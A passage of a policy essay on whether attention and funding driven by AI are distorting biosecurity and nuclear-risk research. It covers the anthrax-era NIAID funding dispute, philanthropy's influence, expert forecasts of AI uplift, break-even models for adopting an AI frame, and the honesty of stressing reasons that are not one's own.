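Officials would then draw on this evidence when they assess the threat. One can look for its influence in an assessment's references and among its advisers. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins published at least seven papers and articles on AI and biology between June 2024 and February 2026, and testified on the subject in December 2025. The roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held in June 2025 included people from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan. Expert advice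 normally reaches legislators through publications, testimony and meetings like these, and any bias in it would reach them the same way.

The loop is complete when funders cite official assessments in their next calls for proposals. The clearest proof would be a funder citing an assessment that relied on research the same funder had paid for. Nobody appears to have documented such a case.

A simple model shows what could correct an error. Let x be the share of attention that AI gets, θ the share it deserves, and w the weight that assessors give to evidence from outside the loop, such as outbreak records, accident reports and intelligence. After each round of funding, the new share is

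x′ = (1 − w)x + wθ

If w is zero, x never changes, so an early mistake lasts indefinitely. If w is 0.2, the error shrinks by a fifth each round and halves in about three rounds. Nobody can measure θ directly, but the model gives a reason to ask how much of any assessment's evidence would exist without AI money.

A loop is hard to test for because most of these signs would also appear if AI really were making biological attacks easier. Funders, researchers and officials would then turn to AI because the facts justified it. Unwelcome results help to separate the two explanations. RAND's null result and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial are decent evidence against bias in the answers, but they don't rule out bias in the choice of questions, because both studies were about AI.

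Two American reports from the summer of 2026 suggest that the wider agenda has survived. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devotes about 37 pages to AI systems and biological data and 87 to detection, attribution, response and resilience, judging by its table of contents. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) adds AI to an existing programme as a sixteenth technology priority. Several of the investments it recommends, including disease surveillance and diagnostics, are old ones now labelled "AI-enabled".

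### What happened after the anthrax letters

Shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005. Much of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIAID's biodefence budget rose from $42 million to $1.658 billion over the same period.

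Many microbiologists thought this was harming their own field. In March 2005 *Science* published Altman, Bassler and colleagues' (2005) *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni*, a protest to the director of NIH. Miller, in *Scientists*, puts the number of signatories at 758. UCSF (2005) reported their complaint that research on a handful of bioweapons agents was diverting money from problems that mattered more to public health, such as tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia.

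The signatories compared grants from two periods, the first lasting five years and the second four years and four months. The last column below adjusts their figures for this difference.

| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change, as published | Change in grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a priority bioweapons agent | 33 | 497 | Up 1,500% | About 17 times as many |
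| Harmless "model" microbes | 490 | 289 | Down 41% | Down 32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | Down 27% | Down 16% |

The published figure of 1,500 per cent is a small error, since a fifteenfold rise is an increase of 1,400 per cent. The declines remain after the adjustment but are smaller.

The official reply, NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), raised the unequal periods and two more serious objections. The signatories had counted grants from only four review panels, while the number of panels handling NIAID's grants in bacterial physiology had grown from 21 to 30. They had also searched grant abstracts, and more abstracts contained the word "plague" than there were grants to study the plague bacterium. Measuring AI's influence by counting papers that mention it will have the same problem.

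NIAID's budget for everything except biodefence grew by 32 per cent between 2001 and 2005, from $1,999 million to $2,646 million, according to its own figures. This contradicts the claim that biodefence took money away from its other work. NIAID also argued that the administration was going to give the new money to some agency, and that a different agency might have shut out academic microbiologists.

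The number of NIAID grants rose by 830 between 2001 and 2005, and biodefence accounted for 792 of these. Grants for other subjects rose by only 38, after rising by 794 in the previous five years, and they were falling by the end. Biodefence may not have caused this slowdown, because a period of rapid growth in the whole NIH budget had just ended. But NIAID still did most of its hiring, training and planning in biodefence.

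Relabelling explains part of the change. NIAID acknowledged that biodefence money now paid for studies of anthrax and plague that general microbiology funds used to support. It also counted some work on tuberculosis, influenza and salmonella as biodefence. Its spending on research into tuberculosis, one of the diseases the protesters thought were neglected, rose by 105 per cent between 2000 and 2004, partly because tuberculosis qualified as biodefence.

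Both sides had something to gain. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, the signatories had received NIH grants or helped to award them, while NIAID was defending its own programme. The protest was also supported by 77 NIH scientists, according to Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency*. A Washington Post editorial took the other side, accusing the microbiologists of not understanding what security officials had been saying about al-Qaeda, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005).

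The figures favour NIAID's argument about money and lend some support to the protesters' argument about direction. Neither side's figures show whether the government had understood the threat. The build-up was largely a response to fear of foreign terrorists. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a specialist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. Ivins had died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attack came from someone working in biodefence, and the government's response greatly increased the number of people in such jobs.

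### One donor and a whole field

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, observed in *Ignore Bill Gates* (2017) that bioterrorism seemed to be "back in fashion". Earlier bursts of interest had followed incidents such as the anthrax letters or a white supremacist's purchase of plague bacteria in 1995, but this one was caused by a speech by Bill Gates.

In 2019 Lentzos made a broader argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Biosecurity covers natural disease, laboratory accidents, negligence and deliberate attacks. Open Philanthropy was interested mainly in global catastrophes, which Lentzos considered among the least likely biological risks. She thought its large grants to a few organisations were absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity. She feared that this could permanently change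 how people in the field thought, what they studied and which policies they proposed. She also pointed out that the donor, unlike a government, did not answer to voters, and that its influence had grown faster than anyone could study it.

Lentzos's article was about catastrophic risk, not AI, but the mechanism is the same. One defender of Open Philanthropy, a professional adviser to philanthropists, objected that she treated total funding as fixed, when the donor's money was mostly new. Governments steer research too, and their attention seldom extends much past the next election. The same defender saw a tension in describing researchers as both highly talented and easily led by a rich donor, and suggested that the donor might simply have persuaded them. Other defenders said her article lacked a worked-out argument that catastrophes deserved less attention.

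*How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a review of the field's donors, stressed that other sources of money exist, and its author was struck by how little philanthropy had gone to catastrophic biological risks. On that view, Open Philanthropy was filling a gap.

Even if the money was new, experienced people were still scarce. One supporter of Open Philanthropy who had talked to biosecurity researchers said they were pleased to have a new funder but wary of the sudden change in what was easiest to get funded. The supporter also thought the grants had redirected some established researchers. This account is second-hand, but it comes from someone sympathetic to the donor.

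The field now has several large private donors. This helps even though most of them cite AI as their reason for giving, because they can still disagree about what to fund, as Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation did over sequencing. But they could all lose interest in a subject with no connection to AI, and adding another AI donor wouldn't solve that.

### Dangers that need no AI

Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued in *AI and Biorisk*, written soon after President Biden's 2023 order on AI, that even non-experts can already cause biological harm without AI. Focusing only on AI could therefore distract from basic gaps in security. Her example was that the rules for overseeing research that makes pathogens more dangerous didn't define clearly enough which experiments counted, a problem whether a scientist or a computer had proposed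 the experiment. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) repeated the point a year later and recommended several layers of safeguards that would work against threats with or without AI.

Batalis objects to a policy that starts with AI and deals with biology only where the two meet. She does not argue that AI is harmless. She praised the DNA screening rule in Biden's order as an example of a useful barrier, and screening would fit well in her layered approach.

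Such a policy could miss the risk of accidents, for example. A laboratory leak requires no attacker, so evaluations of whether chatbots help attackers can't detect this risk. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) describes accidental releases as an already serious vulnerability, but discusses them because AI is expanding what laboratories can do. In this case AI framing brings attention back to a neglected danger, which is some evidence that it doesn't always narrow the range of threats people consider.

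Intent is also neglected. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, Transformer reports, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Most people who could carry out an attack evidently don't want to. Benchmarks can quickly measure what a model knows, but there is no comparable test for how many trained people might become willing to kill, or why.

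### The attackers who are easiest to test

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, makes a related criticism from inside the AI debate. He told Wiblin (2026) in a podcast interview that "the threat modelling has been wrong for a while". He said evaluators have concentrated on novices, while the real gains from AI go to people in the middle of the skill range, such as doctoral students, skilled individuals and moderately capable groups.

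Researchers focus on novices partly because undergraduates are cheaper and easier to recruit than experienced virologists. This distortion is subtler than one caused by a donor's preferences, because researchers are choosing what they can measure on a normal budget.

Wiblin suggested an S-shaped curve to explain why the middle should gain most, and Moulange broadly agreed. A standard formula for such a curve gives the chance of success as

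p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − s))

where s is the attacker's skill and d is the difficulty of the task. Suppose AI adds one unit of skill. Someone four units short of the difficulty goes from a 1.8 per cent chance to 4.7 per cent. Someone half a unit short goes from 38 to 62 per cent. An expert three units above it goes from 95 to 98 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why advice is worth little to people who would fail anyway or succeed anyway.

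The curve alone doesn't show who deserves more attention, because there are many more novices than skilled people. In this example, AI would cause more additional successes among novices if more than about eight of them tried for every person in the middle who did. The answer again depends on intent, and there is little data on that.

In his January 2026 interview, Moulange said that researchers had looked for an effect on novices and hadn't really found one. That is still roughly true of laboratory work, but Zhang and colleagues have since reported large gains for novices on computer-based problems. Moulange's remedy would also mean more research on AI, since he wants evaluators to measure how much it helps experts. He isn't a neutral judge of how much attention AI deserves, because he contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* and went on secondment to the British government after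 the interview. One advantage of the secondment is that officials will hear his criticism directly.

### Assessments from Denmark and Germany

Government bodies outside the main AI debate offer a partial check on this distortion. Denmark's Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness has existed since 2001 and licenses work with materials that people could use to make biological weapons. In June 2026 it published its first national assessment of man-made biological threats since 2020. Sørensen (2026) describes the assessment in detail, in English, in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*.

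The Danish centre concluded that AI gives only a limited advantage to people without professional training, partly because someone has to check a chatbot's answers for errors. It gives competent people a significant advantage, above all in developing new weapons. Specialised tools can help them predict what a genetic change will do, design new genes and check the likely effect of a sequence before making it. The centre also considered older concerns, including weak DNA screening and the growing number of people trained to work with viruses. It estimated that up to 30,000 people have relevant doctorates. It judged that risk depends increasingly on intention and less on access to technology.

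This is close to Moulange's view, and it comes from an agency that works mainly on pathogens. Sørensen draws the same lesson about measurement, arguing that companies build safeguards against novices because novices are the case they can score. She also wants someone to study whether automation will leave trained biologists unemployed and resentful. She admits that this is conjecture, but researchers answering a call for AI benchmarks would never ask this question.

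The Danish assessment isn't fully independent of the AI debate, though. On chatbots, Sørensen says it cites the 2023 classroom exercise at MIT and RAND's study of 2023 models. Both came out of that debate, and both were old by June 2026. If those were the main evidence, the centre's reassuring view of novices may be out of date. Staying out of a fashionable subject can keep an agency from getting caught up in the excitement, but it can also cause the agency to miss the latest results.

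Germany's parliamentary technology assessment office (TAB) reached a similar view in August. TAB's *AI and biotechnology* (2026) says it is still an open question whether AI significantly lowers the barriers to biological weapons, and that this is particularly unlikely for people without laboratory experience. TAB still recommended watching developments closely, and discussed mandatory DNA screening, restricted access to the most powerful biological models and better preparation for pandemics.

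British officials work much more closely with AI companies than Danish officials do, but their public position isn't dramatically different. The head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the biological weapons threat. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports that models tested by the AI Security Institute were getting better at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, from start to finish. If AI money were badly distorting official views, the gap between the British and Danish positions would probably be wider.

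### The case that the emphasis is earned

Several results suggest that the danger of AI-enabled biological weapons has grown, which is a good reason to study it more. In September 2025 scientists reported using an AI model to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They trained the model further on about 15,000 known examples and built its designs in the laboratory. Many worked, and some outperformed natural viruses of the same family. These viruses don't infect people, but Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building layers of defence now, before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon.

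A month later, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that DNA sellers' screening software missed them. The researchers generated about 76,000 designs for 72 harmful proteins, according to *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026). Some screening systems missed up to 100 per cent of the variants of certain proteins, while updated software caught 97 per cent. The researchers gave the fixes to screening providers before publishing. Attention to AI had led them to a real weakness in an old safeguard.

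Nabi sees the opposite distortion. He argues that the US government treats natural pandemics and deliberate attacks as one problem, so pandemic programmes crowd out defences against engineered pathogens. He puts federal spending on pandemic preparedness at about $20 billion in 2024, while the main federal body that tests AI models for biological risk faced a proposed cut. The comparison is uneven because testing software costs far less than making vaccines, but it does show that AI doesn't dominate the federal budget. Nabi has a stronger argument that ordinary surveillance can't detect a truly novel pathogen. But that is also a reason to fund sequencing that doesn't rely on a list of known pathogens, which would help in natural outbreaks too.

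Some specialists believe that the traditional experts are the biased ones. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that assessments create a false sense of security when they count on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people can't learn from texts, as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. Sørensen cites a counterexample, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, laboratories and trained scientists but failed in at least six attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1995. Aum is the better comparison for biology, because living material is harder to control than explosives, but the cult had no AI model to help it work out what had gone wrong.

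In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. If those annual risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 per cent and 14 per cent respectively.

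The experts also thought that safeguards would work. Their median estimate was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4 per cent if companies also protected their models against attempts to get round their safeguards and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk.

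Most participants expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The field's experts were too cautious on this point by at least five years, which counts against the view that the field is prone to hype.

A later survey makes the 1.5 per cent figure harder to accept. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people a very similar question after o3's result was public. If the earlier experts had been right about how much that result mattered, the median might have been near 1.5 per cent, but it was 0.3 per cent again. The comparison is rough, because the participants were different and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, but it suggests that people react more strongly to an imagined test score than to a real one.

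The second group also forecast the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, and its forecasts were far too high. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40 per cent of novices with AI would succeed, while general forecasters were closest, at 16 per cent. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. Experts have therefore underestimated AI on written tests and overestimated it in the laboratory, which looks more like ordinary uncertainty than a consistent bias towards alarm.

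The choice of experts may still matter, because the first survey recruited some of them at workshops on AI and biosecurity. But the general forecasters, who had less reason to care about AI, gave similar answers.

Both surveys left out natural outbreaks. Influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 each killed more than 100,000 people. That is a rate of nearly 4 per cent a year, even without COVID-19, whose origin is still disputed. The experts' AI-adjusted risk is less than half that. Frequency alone can't set priorities, because an engineered pathogen could be much worse than a natural one, as Moulange emphasises. But the frequency of natural pandemics does suggest that AI can deserve a large share of the research on deliberate attacks without deserving the same share of biosecurity as a whole.

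### Quieter nuclear dangers

Nuclear research could develop a similar bias if fear of a computer launching missiles by itself drew people away from more likely routes to war. There is little sign of this in funding so far. Only two of the 27 recent Carnegie grants explicitly concern AI's effect on nuclear risk, and governments have their own military and intelligence analysts, who don't depend on foundations. Politicians are more likely to be distracted this way, because a promise to keep a human in control is easier to explain than most other nuclear dangers.

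Flawed warning data is the danger that AI framing probably helps address. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip produced more false alarms. The risk was that the humans, who were in control throughout, would believe the false warnings. People who start by worrying about AI launching weapons often end up studying this problem, as Mennesson and Harjani did. A sensor specialist could reasonably accept the AI label and continue much the same work.

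The AI frame fits conventional strikes on command systems less well. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in 2018 that countries increasingly use the same satellites, radars and communications for nuclear and conventional war. An attack meant to win a conventional battle could therefore look like preparation for a nuclear one. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged a radar at Armavir that Russia uses to detect missile attacks. A rule about who decides to launch nuclear weapons wouldn't prevent such a misunderstanding. AI is relevant if it helps armies find these targets, but the main remedies are agreements about which systems not to attack and ways to explain an attack quickly.

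The growth of arsenals has the weakest connection to AI. By the Pentagon's estimates, China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. The reasons for that growth have little to do with software. Carnegie still funds some research on arsenal growth. If nuclear research becomes distorted, cuts to these grants would be an early sign, because a researcher who counts warheads can't honestly present the work as a study of AI.

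## When AI framing is worth its costs

An organisation that presents its work as a response to AI may gain money and attention, but it also risks dependence, backlash and distortion. Whether the framing is worthwhile depends largely on how much of the work's value comes from AI.

### Sorting the proposals

AI-independent measures are worth funding even if AI adds nothing to the threat. Some other measures do some good regardless, but justify their full cost only if AI increases the threat. Chatbot tests and similar work achieve nothing unless AI adds to the threat.

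| Class | Biological example | Nuclear example | What the AI frame puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-independent measures | Respirator stockpiles | A hotline between rival capitals | Support from people who dislike AI policy |
| Measures whose value rises with AI | Factories that can switch to a new vaccine within days | Extra checks on missile warnings | Credibility, if advocates exaggerate to justify the cost |
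| Measures that make sense only if AI matters | Tests of whether chatbots help attackers | Safety tests for AI software in nuclear command | The whole budget, if interest in AI falls |

Advocates of a hotline can stop mentioning AI at any time and still have the case that persuaded Washington and Moscow in 1963. This works only if they keep making that case while they use the AI framing. Otherwise, officials may come to see the hotline as an AI project and drop it along with other AI projects. The same applies to advocates of respirators.

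Flexible vaccine factories are harder to classify. In *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) tested three programs that predict whether a viral protein will attach to a human one. Each program missed four to six of 13 well-known pairs. They concluded that software filters can't reliably catch dangerous designs, and that the country needs factories that can switch from peacetime work to emergency production within days.

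The test was small, and it is weak evidence about DNA screening because sellers mostly compare sequences instead of predicting what a protein will attach to. The factories would plainly have helped in 2020, but the AI argument matters for how fast they can switch. A government that expects only natural pandemics might settle for a factory that takes months to switch, which would presumably be cheaper. Advocates who want factories that switch in days therefore have a motive to overstate the AI danger, and if it turns out smaller than they claimed, they may lose the slower factory too. Extra checks on missile warnings are also useful without AI, since false alarms happened in 1979 and 1980, but they are worth more if officers start relying on AI summaries.

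Advocates can hardly avoid the AI frame for measures that make sense only if AI matters. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, urged lawmakers to fund NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which work on preventing AI-enabled bioterrorism. The administration had proposed cutting both, although its AI Action Plan depends on them. Even an administration that wants this work may not fund it, so the people who do it need a plan for years with less money.

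Advocates often group all three classes together. The Atlantic Council lists disease surveillance, countermeasures, tests of AI models and adaptive DNA screening among the AI-related investments that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recommended in July. A legislator who loses interest in AI could cut everything on the list, even though disease surveillance would still be worth having.

Richard Moulange's interview with Wiblin gives donors who worry about AI a reason to look beyond AI models. He considered access controls useful but insufficient, and thought guardrails on models probably wouldn't hold up in the long term. He expected faster development of defensive technology to be the most robust approach.

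### A break-even calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. A programme that doesn't use the AI frame gets 10 units of money every year. With the frame, it gets 16 units in years when AI attracts a lot of attention and 6 in other years. If p is the probability of a high-attention year, its average income with the frame is

16p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 10p

This equals 10 when p is 0.40. If high-attention years are more common than that, the frame brings in more money on average.

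An organisation that wins funding through AI framing may spend some of it on work it wouldn't otherwise have chosen. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that AI safety work focuses too much on a lone attacker with a pandemic virus and pays much less attention to states, terrorist groups, chemical weapons and explosives. A group that thought chemical terrorism was the priority might take AI money and spend part of it on virology tests.

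Suppose, then, that only 75 per cent of the framed money reaches priority work, while all of the unframed money does. The condition becomes

0.75(6 + 10p) = 10

and break-even rises to about 0.73. At p = 0.5 the programme's accounts would show an average income of 11, up from 10, while its spending on priority work had fallen to 8.25. The director might well think the frame was working.

Lean years also cost trained staff. If replacing them takes 2 units in each lean year, break-even is higher again.

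| Assumptions | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Income only | 0.40 |
| Income, with 2 units lost in each lean year | 0.50 |
| 75% of framed money reaches priority work | 0.73 |
| 75% reaches priority work, with 2 units lost in each lean year | 0.79 |

The best evidence on how funding gaps affect staff comes from American biomedical laboratories. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used tax records to follow people whose laboratory's main federal grant lapsed for more than 30 days before the government renewed it. In laboratories with only one such grant, the chance of no longer working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or about 40 per cent. Roughly half of those extra departures seem to have been permanent moves abroad. The effect was largest for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and very small for faculty.

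Three people in a hundred isn't many, so a cost of 2 units could be too high. But those laboratories did eventually get their money. A programme that drops from 16 units to 6 has to make far deeper cuts, and nobody can promise its staff that the money will return.

Policymakers in Washington gave AI danger a lot of attention in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and much less in 2025. Three years out of four is 0.75, just above one of the harder thresholds and just below the other. Four years is far too short a record to rely on, but it suggests that AI framing isn't clearly the better choice for a programme with a steady alternative.

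If income without AI framing is 8 units instead of 10, break-even falls to 0.20 on income alone, and to about 0.47 when a quarter of the framed money is misdirected. This change in unframed income affects break-even much more than staff costs do, so an organisation should spend most of its effort estimating what it would raise without AI framing. For tests of chatbots, that amount is close to zero, so the framing is nearly always worth its costs.

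The model leaves out several things that could change the decision. It counts only each year's money, so it undervalues AI framing when a good year produces a law or a warehouse full of respirators that will still be there after attention fades. It also leaves out the damage to other groups if one organisation's exaggeration discredits the field, which that organisation has little incentive to consider. Several lean years may come in a row, which is much worse for a group without reserves than the average suggests. A group that can save part of its 16 units is in a better position.

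### Practices that protect the gains

Several organisations already do things that should lower these thresholds. The evidence that they help is mostly indirect.

Keeping a second justification that doesn't depend on AI is probably the most useful precaution. The June 2026 letter on DNA screening, which the Foundation for American Innovation helped organise, included one. Its signatories noted that scientists and governments had recognised the biosecurity case for decades. They also argued that keeping records of orders would help investigators trace an attack, which is true whether or not the attacker used AI. The coalition ranged from AI executives to an AI sceptic, which is some evidence that this approach works. Screening also outlasted the 2023 executive order, probably in part because it had a separate justification.

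California offers a small precedent for putting rules into statute while attention lasts. Its August 2022 law on how public universities buy synthetic DNA is still in effect, according to Mehta and Hopkins, and the University of California followed it with purchasing guidance eight months later. A president can't revoke a state law. This one passed before ChatGPT came out, so it didn't depend on the AI boom.

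A statute can also preserve mistakes, especially if legislators write it at the height of an alarm. To address this, the Nuclear Threat Initiative asks Congress to require binding screening rules within a year of enactment and a review every two years after that. Getting a bill passed at all is harder. Mehta and Hopkins point out that Congress is enacting fewer bills than ever.

Carnegie's nuclear consortium pledged its money over two years. Longer grants would protect staff better because they need renewing less often. Tham and colleagues studied biomedical grants that usually ran for four or five years, and found that more than a fifth of successful renewals involved a funding gap of over 30 days. At a one-in-five risk per renewal, a group on one-year grants would face a gap about once every five years, and a group on five-year grants about once every 25 years.

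A second funder may help even more. Tham and colleagues found that funding gaps had no effect on people in laboratories that held several of these grants. A biosecurity group's second funder should ideally have an interest that doesn't depend on AI, or both grants may end at the same time. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that people start leaving early and that even a few months of reserves could help.

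Some organisations state the uncertainty in their claims. The Federation of American Scientists reported after its roundtable that many of the most serious ways AI could contribute to a biological disaster "remain speculative". It warned policymakers against assuming either that impressive AI outputs translate into real-world ability or that today's obstacles will last. One of its background papers links technological hype to "feast-and-famine cycles". An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes what biological design tools have done in tests, then states that they can't yet create a pandemic-capable pathogen from scratch. Nobody seems to have tested whether such caution protects credibility on AI and biological risk. It may attract less attention in the short run, because a frightening headline is easier to write without caveats.

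The Federation also discloses that the Future of Life Institute paid for the roundtable and the report. A member of the institute's staff wrote the background paper on how to frame the risks. Readers can take that into account, though the paper does report RAND's null result and warn against hyperbole. Disclosure doesn't prevent suspicion, and Politico made a story out of grants that Open Philanthropy had itself published. But it probably does prevent a worse story about funding that an organisation had hidden.

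### Other frames on offer

The alternative to AI framing is usually another frame, with its own audience and its own ways of failing.

Pandemic preparedness is the most natural description of respirators, surveillance and vaccines, and it covers unintended outbreaks. But it is politically weak. Yong-Bee Lim wrote for the Federation's roundtable that lingering arguments about COVID-19 have brought heavy scrutiny to the life sciences and polarised discussion of them. A biosecurity group that expects 10 steady units from this frame may be too optimistic, and the frame is no use for nuclear work.

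A national security framing has held up better when the party in power changes, and it suits both nuclear and biological proposals. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues present detection, response and recovery as a form of deterrence, reasoning that an enemy gains less by attacking a country that copes well. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense subtitled its July update "Winning the Race Against Biological Threats". A public-health plan would include much of what both recommend, under plainer names.

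The security frame has costs that its users rarely mention. Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the United States and China can discourage companies from sharing information about suspicious customers. If a Chinese seller turned a buyer away, the buyer could then try an American one. In nuclear policy, the same frame helps people who want more weapons, as the permanent minimum of 400 missiles shows, so a disarmament group that relies on it is arguing from its opponents' premises.

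The newest competing framing is the promise of a strong domestic biotechnology industry. ARI opened its July 2025 recommendations on DNA screening with American "biotechnology leadership" and praised the president's order for putting "America First". In an op-ed on the American Enterprise Institute's website, Anemone Franz put the American DNA synthesis market at $1.6 billion in 2024 and cited a forecast of $9.3 billion by 2034. She argued that suppliers unwilling to comply with a universal screening rule would lose access to that market.

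Congress likes industrial arguments. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”* (Bergeson, 2026) describes the Biotech Investment National Security Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in August. But the industrial frame works only for measures that help an industry, which excludes crisis hotlines and most restrictions on research. It can also tie a safeguard to an unrelated dispute. New Zealand put mandatory DNA screening into a broader gene technology bill, which Mehta and Hopkins report has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

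AI framing can also be hopeful. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Edward You, who helped write the 2010 screening guidance while at the FBI, argues that AI's use in defence deserves at least as much attention as its dangers. A team that really uses AI to design vaccines can say so without predicting a catastrophe. The team may disappoint people if the software doesn't work as promised, but nobody can accuse it of raising a false alarm.

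AI framing has one clear advantage over other frames. It attracts private donors who had not funded this work before, while the security and industrial frames appeal mainly to governments. A biosecurity group could sensibly talk to donors about AI and to senators about China, as long as it would be comfortable with each audience hearing what it told the other.

### Stressing a reason that isn't your own

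Suppose a specialist has spent 20 years preparing for natural pandemics. She asks a donor focused on AI to pay for respirators, and she talks mostly about engineered viruses because that is what the donor worries about. She believes what she says, but engineered viruses aren't why she does the work.

Leahy and Gabe, who want AI companies to stop building more powerful systems, argue that concealing an opinion in cases like this counts as lying if it will predictably mislead people, whatever the motive. They were writing about people in AI safety who privately favoured a halt but publicly supported milder policies. One reader replied that backing a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage, for example, can campaign for $15 as long as they don't misrepresent their preference when the subject comes up. A participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*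 who had moved to Washington agreed that hidden beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest, but thought the accusations of lying and cowardice "feel off".

Both sides of that exchange have a point, and political philosophers offer a way to separate them. John Rawls's *Public Reason Revisited* (1997) discusses "conjecture", in which a speaker argues from what she takes to be other people's beliefs to show them that they can accept a conclusion. Rawls allowed this if it is "sincere and not manipulative", which requires the speaker to explain what she is doing and admit that she doesn't hold the premises herself. The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman later defended conjecture against the charge of insincerity.

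Rawls had religious and moral doctrines in mind, whereas AI framing usually rests on a factual claim, which makes candour more important. A listener can keep her religion after learning that the speaker doesn't share it. But if an expert privately thinks AI adds nothing to the threat, the listener would want to know, because the expert's opinion is part of the evidence.

Michael Neblo discusses an easier standard in *Motive Matters*. Among other things, a speaker must sincerely believe that a person could reasonably give her argument significant weight. The pandemic specialist meets this requirement if she thinks AI might well make engineered outbreaks more likely. A colleague who thinks the idea is nonsense fails it, even if every sentence in his grant application is literally true.

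An organisation can meet that standard and still practise what *Deep Honesty*, by three anonymous writers, calls "shallow honesty", which means saying only true things but choosing them for their effect. The paper's practical objection to this applies well to grant applications. Someone who picks the most persuasive of several messages has probably overestimated its effect, much as the winner of an auction tends to have bid too much. Readers who notice the sales pitch seldom mention it, so she is unlikely to find out. If this is right, the 16 units that an organisation expects from the AI frame are probably too many.

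The specialist may therefore lead with AI, since she believes the argument and the donor cares about it. But she should not let the donor think that AI is her main reason, or that the respirators offer special protection against AI-designed viruses. One sentence in the application can prevent this by saying that she would want the respirators anyway and that AI makes them more urgent. If the donor withdraws after reading it, the donor wanted a different project, and she is better off learning that before she hires anyone.
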